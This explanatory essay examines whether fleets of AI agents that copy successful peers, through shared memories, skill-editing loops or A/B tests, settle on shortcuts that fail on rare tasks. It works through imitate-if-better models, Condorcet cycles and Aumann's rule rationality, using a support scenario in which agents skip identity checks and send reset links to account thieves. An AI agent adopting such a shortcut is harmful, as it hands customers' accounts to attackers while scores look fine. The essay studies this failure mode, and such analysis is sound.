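# Whether AI agents that copy successful peers settle on a shortcut that fails on rare tasks

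## How agents copy success, and what it means for a rule to lock in

An agent that sees a peer do better can copy the peer's method without working out why it succeeds. Economists have modeled what happens to a population in which everyone learns this way. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, with tools such as a database or an email account. Companies run many of these agents side by side and have begun to build systems that pass one agent's successful method to the rest. A method that does slightly better on everyday tasks may then spread to the whole population, even though its failures on rare tasks leave everyone worse off on average.

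Suppose a company uses AI agents to help customers who cannot log in. In nine tickets out of ten, the customer has forgotten a password. In the tenth, a thief has taken over the account and changed the email address on file. Most agents ask a few questions to confirm who the customer is. One agent skips the questions, sends a reset link to the address on file and closes the ticket. The others copy it because it handles forgotten passwords fastest, but the same method sends the link to the thief when an account has been stolen.

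The scene is invented, but people who sell such systems know the problem. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026), a product announcement from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns of "silent" failures that look fine on dashboards, raise no error and often come to light weeks later, when customers complain.

The many running agents form a *fleet*, and any two of them are *siblings*, usually running on the same language model. A *rule* is a way of behaving that an agent applies to every task. The quick method is a *shortcut*, a rule that does slightly better on common tasks than the *careful rule* of asking questions first, but much worse on rare ones. Suppose the shortcut earns the company 10 on a forgotten password and loses it 50 on a stolen account, while the careful rule earns 9 on either.

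### Copying an action and copying a rule

The agents in the scene copy a general rule for handling login problems, and they apply it even to tickets on which they never compared it with anything else. If they copied only a sibling's action on one ticket, they would handle other kinds of ticket as before.

Urbano Arellano and Wang formalize this in *Context-based Imitation and the Evolution of Behavioral Rules*. Their agents face several *task types* (the paper calls them contexts) and compare results only within a type, because a raw score reflects both the quality of the rule and the difficulty of the task. An agent that scores worse than a sibling with an easier ticket has learned little about either rule. Among agents that all handled forgotten passwords, a higher score does point to a better rule, at least for forgotten passwords. But the agent then adopts the sibling's whole rule and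 uses it on every type of task, even though the evidence for switching came from only one.

The copying procedure, *imitate-if-better*, runs in rounds. In each round, every agent draws a task, and each task type appears with a fixed frequency. The agent applies its current rule and gets a score. It then sees the rule and score of one randomly chosen peer that had a task of the same type. If the peer scored strictly higher, the agent switches to the peer's rule with a fixed probability.

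The probability that an agent switches does not depend on the size of the gap. A careful agent that trails by 1 point on a forgotten password is as likely to switch as a shortcut user that trails by 59 points on a stolen account, and forgotten passwords come up nine times as often. With two rules and two task types, the rule that does better on the more frequent type therefore takes over. The shortcut spreads even though agents in the model see the loss on a stolen account at once, while those in the scene see it weeks later.

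The model also rules out an obvious repair, in which an agent copies its sibling's handling of forgotten passwords but keeps its own handling of stolen accounts. Urbano Arellano and Wang point out that adding the combined method to the list of available rules would allow this, and their analysis would then run as before. In the login example, that would change the outcome. The combined rule scores 10 and 9. It ties with the shortcut on forgotten passwords and with the careful rule on stolen accounts, and it beats each on the other task, so no comparison moves an agent away from it. But an agent using the combined rule must tell a stolen account from a forgotten password before it chooses a method. The careful agents do this by asking questions, and asking them loses the point that the shortcut gains.

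### Converging, being worse and being stuck

*Welfare* here means the average payoff over all task types, each weighted by how often it occurs. For the shortcut it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, and for the careful rule it is 9. This calculation needs a common scale for comparing a minute saved with an account lost. The company may have such a scale, but agents that follow imitate-if-better neither need nor use one.

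The worry about shortcuts combines three claims, and some can be true when others are false. The first is that the population converges, so that a single rule's share of users approaches 100 percent. This depends only on how copying works, and a fleet might just as well converge on the careful rule. The second is that the rule it converges on is worse than an available alternative. This depends on the payoffs and on which alternatives exist. If every known method failed on stolen accounts, the quickest of them would be the right one to use. The third is that the population cannot easily leave the rule. *Lock-in* is a state in which all agents use one rule and copying alone cannot bring back another.

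Strictly speaking, lock-in never happens in the model of Urbano Arellano and Wang. They assume a continuum of agents, in effect infinitely many, and prove that no rule's share falls to zero in finite time, so the careful rule only dwindles. But a real fleet is finite. If it has 1,000 agents and the careful rule's share drops below one in a thousand, no agent uses the rule and none can copy it. As the paper notes, the process with finitely many agents is an absorbing Markov chain, a random process with states it cannot leave once it enters them. Long before the careful rule disappears, the few agents still using it would help little, because the same comparisons would keep spreading the shortcut.

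A fleet can return to the careful rule without copying. An engineer can restore last month's version, or an agent can try something new and rediscover the rule. How firmly a fleet is stuck therefore depends a good deal on what it stores, which varies among current systems.

### How one AI agent's rule reaches another

Language-model agents can copy a peer's way of working without watching that peer. They can pick it up through shared records of past work, stored skills and memories, or the choices of the people who run the fleet.

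Anthropic, Claude's developer, sells a service that uses shared records. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews agents' past sessions and stored memories, extracts patterns and shares them across agents. *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, a news report in The Decoder, says the process reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then builds a new memory without duplicates or stale entries, leaving the original intact. If one login ticket in a thousand concerned a stolen account, a random sample of 100 sessions would contain no such ticket about nine times in ten.

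The patterns that Anthropic lists include recurring mistakes and workflows that agents converge on. The workflows are more worrying, because a workflow can be common without being good. Once most of the login agents send the link immediately, a review of their sessions will find that workflow in most of them and could spread it to the few agents that still ask questions. Developers can choose to review changes before they take effect, and they can go back to the original, which is left unchanged.

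A *skill* is a stored, reusable procedure that an agent loads when a task looks similar to the ones it was written for. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a system prompt, which is always active, and from a memory of past episodes, which records what happened but contains no procedure. The survey defines a skill as having instructions, tools, a flow of control, intended effects, an activation condition and limits on where it applies. The activation condition and limits matter most here. A skill marked "forgotten passwords only" would confine the shortcut to cases where it does no harm, provided the agent can recognise a forgotten password. With looser limits, the skill would act as a rule in the full sense, and the agent would apply the shortcut to stolen accounts too.

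*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes close to imitate-if-better for a whole fleet of agents. During the day, agents belonging to different users upload records of their work. At night, another agent reads the records of both successes and failures and proposes edits to a shared set of skills. The system runs the old and new versions of a skill on relevant tasks from that day, and a language model compares the outcomes. If the new version does better, every agent has it the next morning.

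Ma and colleagues reason that the deployed skills cannot degrade over time, because only improvements are deployed. That holds for the tasks in the nightly test, but not necessarily for others. If one login ticket in ten involves a stolen account, about 35 percent of tests with ten login tickets (0.9 to the tenth power) will include no stolen account. The editing agent also reads failed sessions, which gives some protection as long as somebody has noticed that they failed. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a similar loop, with a variant that reinforces behaviours common to high-scoring runs. It synchronises new versions of a skill across devices and agents, and keeps the old ones so that users can roll back.

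Agents can also pick up a way of working from stored memories. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and stores past experiences, each with the request that prompted it and a running estimate of its usefulness. For a new request, the system picks out memories of similar requests and ranks them by both similarity and usefulness. After each use, the estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward just received. If that fraction is one tenth, a memory valued at 10 drops to 4 after a loss of 50. A larger loss therefore lowers the estimate more, whereas imitate-if-better ignores the size of a failure. Even so, agents often favour successes in what they store. *Learning by Doing* (2026) builds skills only from verified successes, and *When Not to Imitate* (2026) found that success-based skills can strengthen an agent's preference for a similar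 but wrong tool.

Sometimes human operators do the copying. AWS's *A/B testing*, a product documentation page, describes a gateway that splits live sessions between two configurations of an agent, which may differ in their instructions, tool descriptions or underlying model. Automatic evaluators score each session, and the service reports each configuration's mean score and whether the difference is statistically significant. The operator then routes traffic to the winner. *Let your customers shape your agents*, from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, proposes comparing variants on outcomes such as the resolution rate (how often the agent resolves requests on its own) and invites operators to send all traffic to the winning variant.

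Averaging over all sessions, instead of comparing results within one task type, could save the careful rule. If the evaluators scored a stolen account at −50, the shortcut would average 4 against the careful rule's 9 and lose. If they rewarded quickly closed tickets, the shortcut would win. The result depends on whether the loss enters the score before the test ends, and complaints that arrive weeks later may well come too late. Testing can also preserve a way back from the shortcut. Decagon, another vendor of support agents, reserves at least 20 percent of traffic as a control group when a customer runs several experiments. This keeps an alternative in use during the tests, but a full rollout removes it from live traffic.

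### Rule-rationality, the optimistic hypothesis

The game theorist Robert Aumann offers a respectable argument that rules which spread in this way should be good ones. He wanted to reconcile mainstream economics, in which people choose well, with the many errors that behavioural economists have found in experiments. *Rule Rationality* (Aumann, 2017) distinguishes act rationality, choosing the best act in each situation, from rule rationality, choosing for each kind of situation a rule that is "best on the whole, or usually, but not necessarily always". Rule-rational people adopt the rule that does best on average over the situations they meet, and accept its occasional failures.

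One of Aumann's examples is the ultimatum game, in which two strangers in separate rooms have $100 to divide. One makes an offer, and if the other refuses it, neither gets anything. Responders usually refuse $20, although it is better than nothing and the two will never deal with each other again. The refusal is a mistake when judged as a single act, but it makes more sense as the result of a rule against letting people mistreat you. That rule presumably works well in everyday dealings, and people bring it with them into the laboratory.

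In a lecture covered by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Aumann argued that people can end up with good rules without working them out, because rules of thumb evolve, biologically or culturally, and those that do not benefit their users will not survive. In his paper *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019), he allows that these rules may work poorly in exceptional or contrived cases, because evolution works on what is common. Applied to a fleet of agents, the hypothesis is that copying among siblings is a fast form of cultural evolution. The surviving rule should then produce the highest welfare, and its failure on the occasional stolen account would be an acceptable tradeoff.

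Aumann, however, also uses a second standard in his own summary. He calls rules of thumb often optimal, meaning that no other rule would do better "in most situations". The shortcut is optimal by that test, since no available rule beats it on most login tickets, but by average payoff it is less than half as good as the careful rule. The two standards agree when rare failures are mild. If a stolen account brought the company 0 under the shortcut instead of −50, the shortcut would average 9, the same as the careful rule. The standards disagree when rare failures are severe, and then it matters which one the copying process enforces. Natural selection can respond to the size of a disaster, because a bigger one leaves fewer descendants. Under imitate-if-better, a rule that trails by 59 points on a ticket loses no more followers than one that trails by a single point.

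## Two task types and two rules: the common task decides

With only two task types and two rules, the outcome of copying can be calculated exactly. Urbano Arellano and Wang did this in 2023 for an earlier version of their model, which had a finite number of agents. In that version, an agent looks at every peer that had the same type of task, while in the 2026 version it looks at just one. Copying favors the same rule in both versions, but how fast that rule spreads and whether the other disappears depend on the version, and so does how well the term "lock-in" fits.

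### One round of copying

The 2023 model has N agents and two task types, A and B. In the login example, A is a forgotten password and B is a stolen account. Each agent starts with one of two rules, the shortcut s or the careful rule c. A round has three steps:

1. Each agent draws a task independently of the others. The task is A with probability p and B with probability q = 1 − p.
2. The agent applies its rule and receives a payoff that depends only on the rule and the task. The shortcut earns u_A(s) on task A and u_B(s) on task B. The careful rule earns u_A(c) and u_B(c).
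3. The agent looks at everyone else who drew the same task. If anyone scored higher, it adopts that agent's rule for the next round.

In a group of 100 login agents, half start on each rule and p = 0.9. In a typical round, about 90 of them get a forgotten password. About 45 of these use the shortcut and score 10. The other 45 use the careful rule, score 9, see the higher scores and switch to the shortcut. The remaining ten agents get a stolen account. The five using the careful rule score 9, while the five using the shortcut lose 50 and switch to the careful rule. After one round, about 90 agents use the shortcut and 10 use the careful rule.

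In the next round, the split typically stays at 90 to 10, although nearly all the careful agents are new. Nine of the ten careful agents typically get a forgotten password and switch to the shortcut. The tenth gets a stolen account, and so do about nine shortcut users, who all copy it. Agents that just dealt with a stolen account therefore use the careful rule on their next ticket, whatever it is, and everyone else uses the shortcut.

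### The four theorems

According to Theorem 1, the population is certain to reach consensus. Write X_t for the number of agents that use the shortcut after round t. If the two rules never tie, then for any N,

P(X_t = 0 or X_t = N from some round onwards) = 1.

This is because every agent draws task A in the same round with probability p^N, which may be tiny but is never zero. When that happens, a single shortcut user converts all the others. The chance that the population has not reached consensus after t rounds is therefore at most (1 − p^N)^t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. Consensus is permanent because no agent then has a different rule to copy.

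Theorem 2 covers the case in which rule r beats rule r′ on both tasks, so that u_A(r) > u_A(r′) and u_B(r) > u_B(r′). If at least one agent starts with r, the population ends in consensus on r with probability 1. No user of r ever sees a peer do better, so the number of users never falls, and the consensus that Theorem 1 guarantees must be on r. Copying therefore spreads the better rule even if no agent understands why it works.

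The interesting case is a conflict, in which the shortcut is better on A and the careful rule is better on B. Theorem 3 settles it for large populations. If u_A(s) > u_A(c), u_B(c) > u_B(s) and p > 1/2, then

P(consensus on s) → 1 as N → ∞,

provided that both rules start with a fixed share of the population. The rule that does better on the more frequent task wins.

This follows from a short calculation. Suppose both rules are still in use after a round of copying. Unless every agent drew the task its own rule is bad at, all agents that drew A now use the shortcut and all that drew B now use the careful rule. The careful rule disappears in the next round if none of its users draws B. An agent does not prevent this if it uses the shortcut, which has probability p, or if it uses the careful rule but draws A, which has probability q × p. These add up to p(1 + q) for one agent, so the careful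 rule disappears with probability (p(1 + q))^N in a population of N agents. By the same reasoning, the shortcut disappears with probability (q(1 + p))^N.

Because p is larger than q, the careful rule is more likely to disappear than the shortcut, and the odds of this grow exponentially with N. Even with task frequencies of 55 and 45 percent, the odds in favour of the shortcut are roughly four to one with 10 agents and several hundred thousand to one with 100. A small team might therefore settle on either rule, but in a large fleet the task frequencies determine which rule survives.

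### When the winning rule is the worse one

None of this reasoning used the size of any payoff. Theorem 4 draws the consequence for welfare: there is an open set of payoffs for which the winning rule has a lower average payoff than the rule it displaces. In symbols,

p × u_A(s) + q × u_B(s) < p × u_A(c) + q × u_B(c).

In an open set, small enough changes to the numbers leave the result intact, so the harm does not depend on exact values. In the running example, the shortcut averages 4 and the careful rule averages 9. If each of the four payoffs behind these averages moved up or down by less than half a point, the shortcut would still win and still have the lower average.

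To see how large a loss has to be before copying does harm, write g for what the shortcut gains on a common task and l for what it loses on a rare one, both measured against the careful rule. The shortcut lowers welfare when q × l exceeds p × g, or equivalently when

l / g > p / q.

The shortcut does worse on average when its loss on a rare task, divided by its gain on a common one, exceeds the ratio of the common task's frequency to the rare task's. In the running example, the gain is 10 − 9 = 1, the loss is 9 − (−50) = 59 and the ratio of frequencies is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the loss is more than six times the threshold.

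The condition also shows why a trivial advantage is dangerous. If the shortcut were better on forgotten passwords by only 0.01 points, it would spread exactly as before, because the agents respond to any gap. But a loss of just 0.09 points on a stolen account would now make it the worse rule.

Changing how often accounts are stolen, while keeping the payoffs of the running example, gives the following picture. The shortcut wins in every row.

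| Share of stolen accounts | Loss-to-gain ratio above which the shortcut harms | Average payoff of the shortcut | Average payoff of the careful rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | −14 | 9 |
| 10% | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 7 | 9 |
| 1% | 99 | 9.4 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 9.94 | 9 |

If fewer than one login ticket in 60 concerns a stolen account, the shortcut has the higher average payoff and the fleet is right to adopt it. A rare failure has to do a lot of harm to outweigh a gain on nearly every ticket. The shortcut does the most damage when stolen accounts make up just under half of login tickets. At 49 percent, the whole fleet still adopts the shortcut, and its average payoff is more than 28 points lower than it would be under the careful rule. At 51 percent, the whole fleet adopts the careful rule, even though the consequences of each rule have barely changed.

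These results bear directly on Aumann's proposal, to which the 2023 paper responds, and his hope that rules that spread will usually be good. Theorem 3 supports the claim in *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* that evolution works on what is common, but Theorem 4 shows that a rule can win on the common task without working well on average.

How often the two rules disagree depends on the gains and losses a fleet meets. Suppose, for illustration, that g and l were independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With 10 percent rare tasks, l would exceed 9 × g in one case out of 18, and copying would choose correctly in the other 17. But a login shortcut saves a minute and can lose an account, so there is no reason to expect its gains and losses to come from the same range.

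Economists knew of the underlying flaw before anyone modelled several task types. Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, studied a single task with random payoffs and showed that agents who copy whoever did better can all end up choosing the action with the lower average payoff. In Schlag's example, agents abandon a gamble that usually pays little but occasionally pays a lot, and switch to a modest but certain payoff because it is higher in most comparisons.

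The login example fits this setting if the agents stop sorting their tickets by type. The careful rule then yields 9 every time, and the shortcut looks like a gamble that yields 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 otherwise. When a shortcut user and a careful agent compare results, the shortcut comes out ahead with probability 0.9, the same as when they compare only results on the same type of ticket. The trouble in this example therefore comes from counting wins, and ignoring the task types would not fix it.

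### How fast, and how firmly, the shortcut takes over

Theorem 1 guarantees eventual consensus, but reaching it can take a very long time. The figures below are calculated from the copying rules of the two versions, and Urbano Arellano and Wang do not report them.

In the 2023 version, the share of shortcut users jumps to about 90 percent in the first round and hovers there, as it did with the 100 login agents, until a round in which no careful agent gets a stolen account. By the formula derived above, the chance of that in each round is about (0.9 × 1.1)^N, or 0.99^N. For 100 agents it is 37 percent, so the careful rule typically lasts about three rounds. For 1,000 agents it is 0.004 percent, and the average wait is about 23,000 rounds, or more than six years if each agent handled ten login tickets a day. With 10,000 agents, the agents would in practice never reach consensus.

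So a large fleet of this kind does not lock in, at least in the sense of having only one rule left, because about a tenth of its agents use the careful rule at any moment. But this helps customers little. The careful agents are the ones whose last ticket was a stolen account, which has no bearing on who gets the next one. Nine out of ten stolen accounts still go to an agent using the shortcut, and the average payoff is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5, barely above the 4 it would be if every agent used the shortcut. However, an engineer could find the careful rule in the agents that still use it and restore it to everyone.

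The 2026 version behaves quite differently. Write x for the share of agents that use the shortcut, and suppose that an agent always copies a peer that did better. A careful agent switches if it gets a forgotten password, with probability 0.9, and the one peer it looks at uses the shortcut, with probability x. Since careful agents make up a share 1 − x of the population, the shortcut gains 0.9 × x × (1 − x). It loses 0.1 × x × (1 − x) to the careful rule through stolen accounts. The net change in one round is therefore

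0.8 × x × (1 − x).

The shortcut's share starts at 1 percent and rises to about 6 percent after three rounds, 17 percent after five, 45 percent after seven and 83 percent after nine. It passes 98 percent in round 11. By then the number of careful agents is falling by about four-fifths each round, and by round 13 a fleet of 1,000 would have fewer than one left on average. At ten login tickets a day, the takeover would be complete within a day and a half.

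If agents copied a better peer only one time in ten, the net change would be a tenth as large, so the same rise would take a little over 100 rounds. Copying less often delays the takeover but doesn't change its direction.

This calculation assumes an infinitely large population, so shares move exactly as expected, but in real fleets they also depend on luck. For the single-task setting, Schlag proved that over any fixed number of rounds, a large enough finite population stays arbitrarily close to the path calculated for an infinite one, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Eleven rounds is a short period, so the approximation should work well for a fleet of 1,000 that starts with ten shortcut users. The result does not cover the very long run, in which the last few users of a rule can disappear by chance.

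Agents that see more of their peers are slower to agree because more of them copy a rare rule when it scores well. Suppose a large fleet of shortcut users includes one careful agent. With probability 0.9, the careful agent gets a forgotten password, sees that the shortcut scores better and switches to it. With probability 0.1, it gets a stolen account. In the 2023 version, every other agent with a stolen account then sees its score and copies its rule. In the 2026 version, each of them looks at one random peer with the same kind of ticket, so on average only one finds the careful agent.

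The same reasoning covers everything in between. If each agent looks at m peers with the same type of task and copies the best of them, then a lone careful agent that gets a stolen account keeps its rule and passes it on to m others on average. Counting the nine times out of ten that it switches, one careful agent leaves behind an average of

0.1 × (m + 1)

careful agents in the next round. With one peer, this is 0.2 and the careful rule dies out. With nine peers it is exactly 1, and with ten or more it exceeds 1, so a handful of careful agents can multiply. They do not take over, because their advantage ends once most agents with stolen accounts have already found one of them. With 20 peers, their share settles at about 8 percent.

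Seeing one or two more peers therefore doesn't solve the problem. Schlag (1996) similarly found, in *Which one should I imitate?*, that agents facing a single task can still lower their expected payoff when they observe two peers and copy the best result. In the login fleet, a second peer raises the number of careful successors only from 0.2 to 0.3. Agents also need to see more peers as the dangerous task becomes rarer. If stolen accounts made up 1 percent of tickets, an agent would have to see at least 100 peers, all with the same kind of ticket, before the careful rule could survive.

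Once the fleet is large, "lock-in" describes the one-peer version well but not the 2023 version, where some agents still use the alternative. In both versions, the shortcut dominates and average payoffs fall by about half.

### What ties do

So far the shortcut has scored 10 on a forgotten password and the careful rule 9. That difference disappears if the fleet records only whether the customer got back into the right account. Both rules then pass on a forgotten password, so no agent has a reason to switch. Agents switch only after comparing results on stolen accounts, where the careful rule passes and the shortcut fails. The careful rule therefore wins, even though nine out of ten tickets are forgotten passwords.

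The careful rule wins slowly, though. In the one-peer version, its share c now grows by 0.1 × c × (1 − c) per round, since only one ticket in ten distinguishes the two rules. Going from 1 percent to 98 percent takes about 85 rounds, nearly eight times as long as the shortcut needed with its one-point advantage. The careful rule also needs at least one initial user. If the whole fleet had already adopted the shortcut, then even under pass-or-fail scoring, all agents would tie on forgotten passwords and fail on stolen accounts.

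A shortcut therefore needs a visible advantage on the common task to spread, most obviously being faster or using less computing. If a fleet scores runs on success first and then ranks the successful ones by time or computing used, the shortcut would regain its advantage on nine tickets out of ten. The second criterion may be intended only as a tie-breaker, but it decides almost every comparison if both rules nearly always succeed on common tasks.

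For the same reason, a coarse payoff scale can be safer than a fine one. If the login company rounded every payoff to the nearest ten, the one-point difference between the rules on a forgotten password would disappear, because both would score 10. On a stolen account, one rule would still score 10 and the other −50. Rounding removes small gains from the comparison but keeps large losses, which is roughly what this fleet needs. It would be a poor choice where small gains on common tasks matter most.

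Pass-or-fail scores also help when luck plays a part. Suppose the shortcut passes a given type of task with probability a and the careful rule passes it with probability b. When two agents with such a task, one using each rule, compare results in the one-peer version, the shortcut does better with probability a × (1 − b) and worse with probability b × (1 − a). The difference is a − b. The sum of these differences over both task types, weighted by frequency, is the difference in overall pass rates. Agents that copy any better result will then spread the rule with the higher overall pass rate, which is a much better standard than doing better on the common task.

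Pass-or-fail scoring protects the careful rule only as long as that rule passes more often. Suppose its questions annoy customers, and 15 percent of those who forgot their password give up before answering. The careful rule now passes 85 percent of forgotten passwords and all stolen accounts, or 86.5 percent of tickets. The shortcut passes 90 percent and wins. If handing an account to a thief costs the company more than 1.35 times as much as an abandoned password reset, the fleet has again chosen the worse rule. If only 10 percent of these customers gave up, the careful rule would pass 91 percent of tickets and win. Pass-or-fail scoring keeps trivial gains from affecting the choice, but it treats all failures as equally bad, although a company that cares about stolen accounts presumably considers them worse than abandoned resets.

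### A rule with a single user

New shortcuts usually begin with one agent, as in the login example. Theorem 3 doesn't cover this case because it requires both rules to start with a fixed share of the population, but the 2023 paper addresses it in a footnote. If the agent's first ticket is a stolen account, the agent loses 50, sees a careful agent do better and drops the shortcut, which then disappears. If the first ticket is a forgotten password, every other agent with a forgotten password sees the higher score and copies the shortcut, which spreads to about 90 percent of the fleet in a single round. In a large population, a single agent's shortcut therefore wins with a probability of about 90 percent rather than near certainty.

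In the one-peer version, the figure is slightly lower, at about 84 percent. A successful first ticket brings the shortcut only one new user on average, so it can still vanish if its few users get stolen-account tickets in the next rounds. If it survives those rounds, it is hard to stop. A company therefore has its best chance of avoiding the problem during the first user's early tickets, but only if someone notices the loss at once, as the agents in the model do.

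A careful agent in a fleet that already uses the shortcut has much poorer prospects. Urbano Arellano and Wang claim that the population absorbs small mutations, in which a few agents switch from the shared rule to another. This is right for both versions in the long run, but the calculations above suggest that absorption can take far longer in one than in the other.

Suppose that ten agents in a fleet of 1,000 go back to asking questions. In the one-peer version, about two of them still do so after the first round, and soon none do. In the 2023 version, the careful rule disappears at once only if all ten get a forgotten password, which has a probability of 0.9^10, or 35 percent. Otherwise, at least one of them gets a stolen account, the other agents with stolen accounts copy it, and about 100 agents use the careful rule by the next round. The careful rule still dies out eventually, because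 the shortcut remains very likely to win, but that takes about 23,000 rounds on average. In the meantime, the share of agents using the shortcut hovers around 90 percent again.

Regular experimentation would also keep a few agents on the careful rule in the one-peer version. If 1 percent of the shortcut users tried asking questions again after each round, most of them would copy the shortcut again in the next, and the careful rule's share would level off at about 1.3 percent. About four in five of these agents would be new experimenters, and about one in ten would have copied the rule from a sibling in the latest round.

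## Many task types and rules: one winner or endless turnover

Real login agents see more than two kinds of ticket and know more than two ways of handling them. With two task types, the more frequent one determines which rule takes over, but with a dozen, none may make up half of the work. Urbano Arellano and Wang extend their analysis to any finite number of task types and rules in the 2026 version of their paper, earlier circulated as *Social Learning of General Rules*. They find that copying either leads to one predictable winner or, in the cases they can solve, never settles.

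### Task types as voters

Take two rules, i and j. Add up the frequencies of the task types on which i scores higher, subtract those on which j scores higher, and multiply by σ, the probability that an agent copies a peer that did better. The result is the *pairwise advantage* of i over j:

W_ij = σ × (share of tasks on which i beats j − share on which j beats i).

If agents always copy a better peer, the shortcut's advantage over the careful rule is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The careful rule's advantage over the shortcut is −0.8. A matrix W holds these numbers for every pair of rules, and it is all one needs to predict what happens next. If x_i(t) is the share of agents that use rule i in round t, then

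x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) × (1 + Σ_j W_ij × x_j(t)).

The sum is rule i's average advantage over the rules now in use, weighted by each rule's number of users. A rule that does well against popular rules gains users, and its performance against unused rules has no effect.

The matrix has the form of an election between each pair of rules. Each task type counts as a vote for whichever rule scores higher on it, weighted by the type's frequency, and ties count for neither rule. In voting theory, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote is called a *Condorcet winner*. According to Theorem 1 of the paper, the population converges on a rule if and only if that rule is a Condorcet winner.

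A rule that beats all others has a positive average advantage whatever the others' shares are, so it gains users every round and cannot level off below 100 percent. Conversely, suppose nearly all agents use rule i, but rule j beats it. Almost every peer that a user of j meets then uses i, so j gains on i round after round and the population moves away from consensus.

### When rare tasks outvote a common one

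Suppose forgotten passwords make up 45 percent of tickets, and eleven other types make up 5 percent each. The shortcut wins on forgotten passwords and fails on the other types, which are each rare but together account for 55 percent of tickets. Its advantage is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so the careful rule takes over. A shortcut that fails on rare tasks can win only if those tasks together make up less than half of the total.

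Ties can make it easier for the shortcut to win. If it failed on only seven of the eleven types and tied on the other four, it would win by 45 to 35. It could even take over a fleet in which the two rules tied on 97 percent of tickets, if it won on 2 percent and lost on 1, but with an advantage of only 0.01 this would take a long time.

The same alternative also has to beat the shortcut across the rare types. Instead of one careful rule for all eleven, the fleet might have eleven specialized rules, each with the one question that prevents one kind of failure. Each would then lose to the shortcut on forgotten passwords, beat it on its own type and tie with it on the other ten, where both fail. The shortcut would beat each rule by 45 to 5 and become the Condorcet winner, although it fails on most tickets.

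### The median ticket

A Condorcet winner need not exist, but Urbano Arellano and Wang give a condition that guarantees one, adapted from the economist Duncan Black's 1948 work on committees. The task types must fit in one order and the rules in another so that, for every pair of rules, all task types below some cutoff favor the lower rule and all those above it favor the higher one. There must also be a median type, with less than half of all tasks on either side of it. The rule that scores best on the median type is then the Condorcet winner.

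Login tickets could plausibly fit, with ticket types ordered by risk and rules by how much they check. Suppose the payoffs are as follows:

| Rule | Forgotten password (40%) | New phone (30%) | Stolen account (30%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10 | 5 | −50 | −9.5 |
| One question | 9 | 9 | −30 | −2.7 |
| Full check | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8.3 |

The median ticket comes from a customer with a new phone, and asking one question works best for those tickets. That rule beats asking nothing by 60 to 40 and beats the full check by 70 to 30. A rule that checks more than this loses on the median type and all safer types, which together make up more than half of the tickets. A rule that checks less also loses, because the median type and all riskier types make up more than half too.

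So the fleet converges and avoids the most reckless rule, but the rule it adopts has an average payoff of −2.7 when 8.3 was available. The median condition determines whether copying leads to one shared rule, not whether that rule is good. Losses from stolen accounts could be a hundred times larger without changing the median ticket.

### Three rules that replace one another

Without such an ordering, majority comparisons can form a cycle. Urbano Arellano and Wang construct an example with three rules and three task types, which have frequencies of 5/12, 1/3 and 1/4. It concerns beliefs about income, but the same rankings could arise for login agents that choose among an emailed reset link, a code sent by text message and identity questions.

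| Ticket | Frequency | Best rule | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten password | 5/12 | Email link | Text code | Questions |
| Customer has lost the old email address | 1/3 | Text code | Questions | Email link |
| Thief controls the customer's phone number | 1/4 | Questions | Email link | Text code |

The rankings are plausible. An email link is the quickest fix for a forgotten password, but it is useless to someone who cannot open the email. When a thief controls the phone number, a text code lets the thief into the account. An email link keeps the thief out, and asking questions does the same while also revealing the fraud.

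With σ = 0.24, the pairwise advantages are:

- text codes over questions: 0.24 × (5/12 + 4/12 − 3/12) = 0.12
- questions over email links: 0.24 × (4/12 + 3/12 − 5/12) = 0.04
- email links over text codes: 0.24 × (5/12 + 3/12 − 4/12) = 0.08

Every rule loses to one of the others, so by Theorem 1 the population cannot converge on any of them.

Suppose 99.8 percent of agents start with text codes and 0.1 percent with each of the other rules. Email links beat text codes, so their share grows by about 8 percent per round. Because that share starts so small, more than 95 percent of agents still use text codes for about 50 rounds. By about round 90, more than half use email links. (The timings here and below follow from the equation of motion; the paper does not report them.)

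Meanwhile, the agents that ask questions have mostly been meeting agents that use text codes, the one rule that beats theirs, so fewer than one in ten million agents still ask questions. Once email links dominate, that share starts to grow, but only by about 4 percent per round. More than 95 percent of agents therefore stay on email links for about 350 rounds, or five weeks at ten login tickets a day. Then asking questions takes over, text codes replace it, and the cycle starts again.

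Gains and losses all cancel at only one mixture, with half of the agents on email links, a third on questions and a sixth on text codes. The population settles there only if it starts exactly there. Agents all respond at once to the current round's shares, so they overshoot, and the shares circle the balance point. Close to that point, a circuit takes about 160 rounds and ends about 13 percent further out than it began. Far from it, each circuit lasts about 27 percent longer than the one before, and the periods of near-consensus keep getting longer. By Theorem 2, from any other starting point at which all three rules are in use, the shares never converge, and the population moves ever closer to the states in which at least one rule has almost vanished. In continuous-time versions of such models, the shares often keep circulating without drifting outward.

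The balance point is also the equilibrium of a two-player game in which each player picks a rule and the matrix W gives the payoffs. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, use such equilibria to choose among AI agents when people's preferences form a cycle, and they treat every agent in the equilibrium mixture as a winner. An operator could likewise hold the three login rules at fixed shares, but the agents would have to stop copying each other for those shares to last.

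### A finite fleet stops somewhere

A share of one in ten million means something only in an infinite population. In a fleet of 10,000 with the same starting shares, ten agents ask questions at first. Their number falls by about 12 percent a round on average, and after 40 rounds probably none are left. The only rule that could beat email links is then gone, so email links have in effect already won, even though about 98 percent of the fleet still uses text codes.

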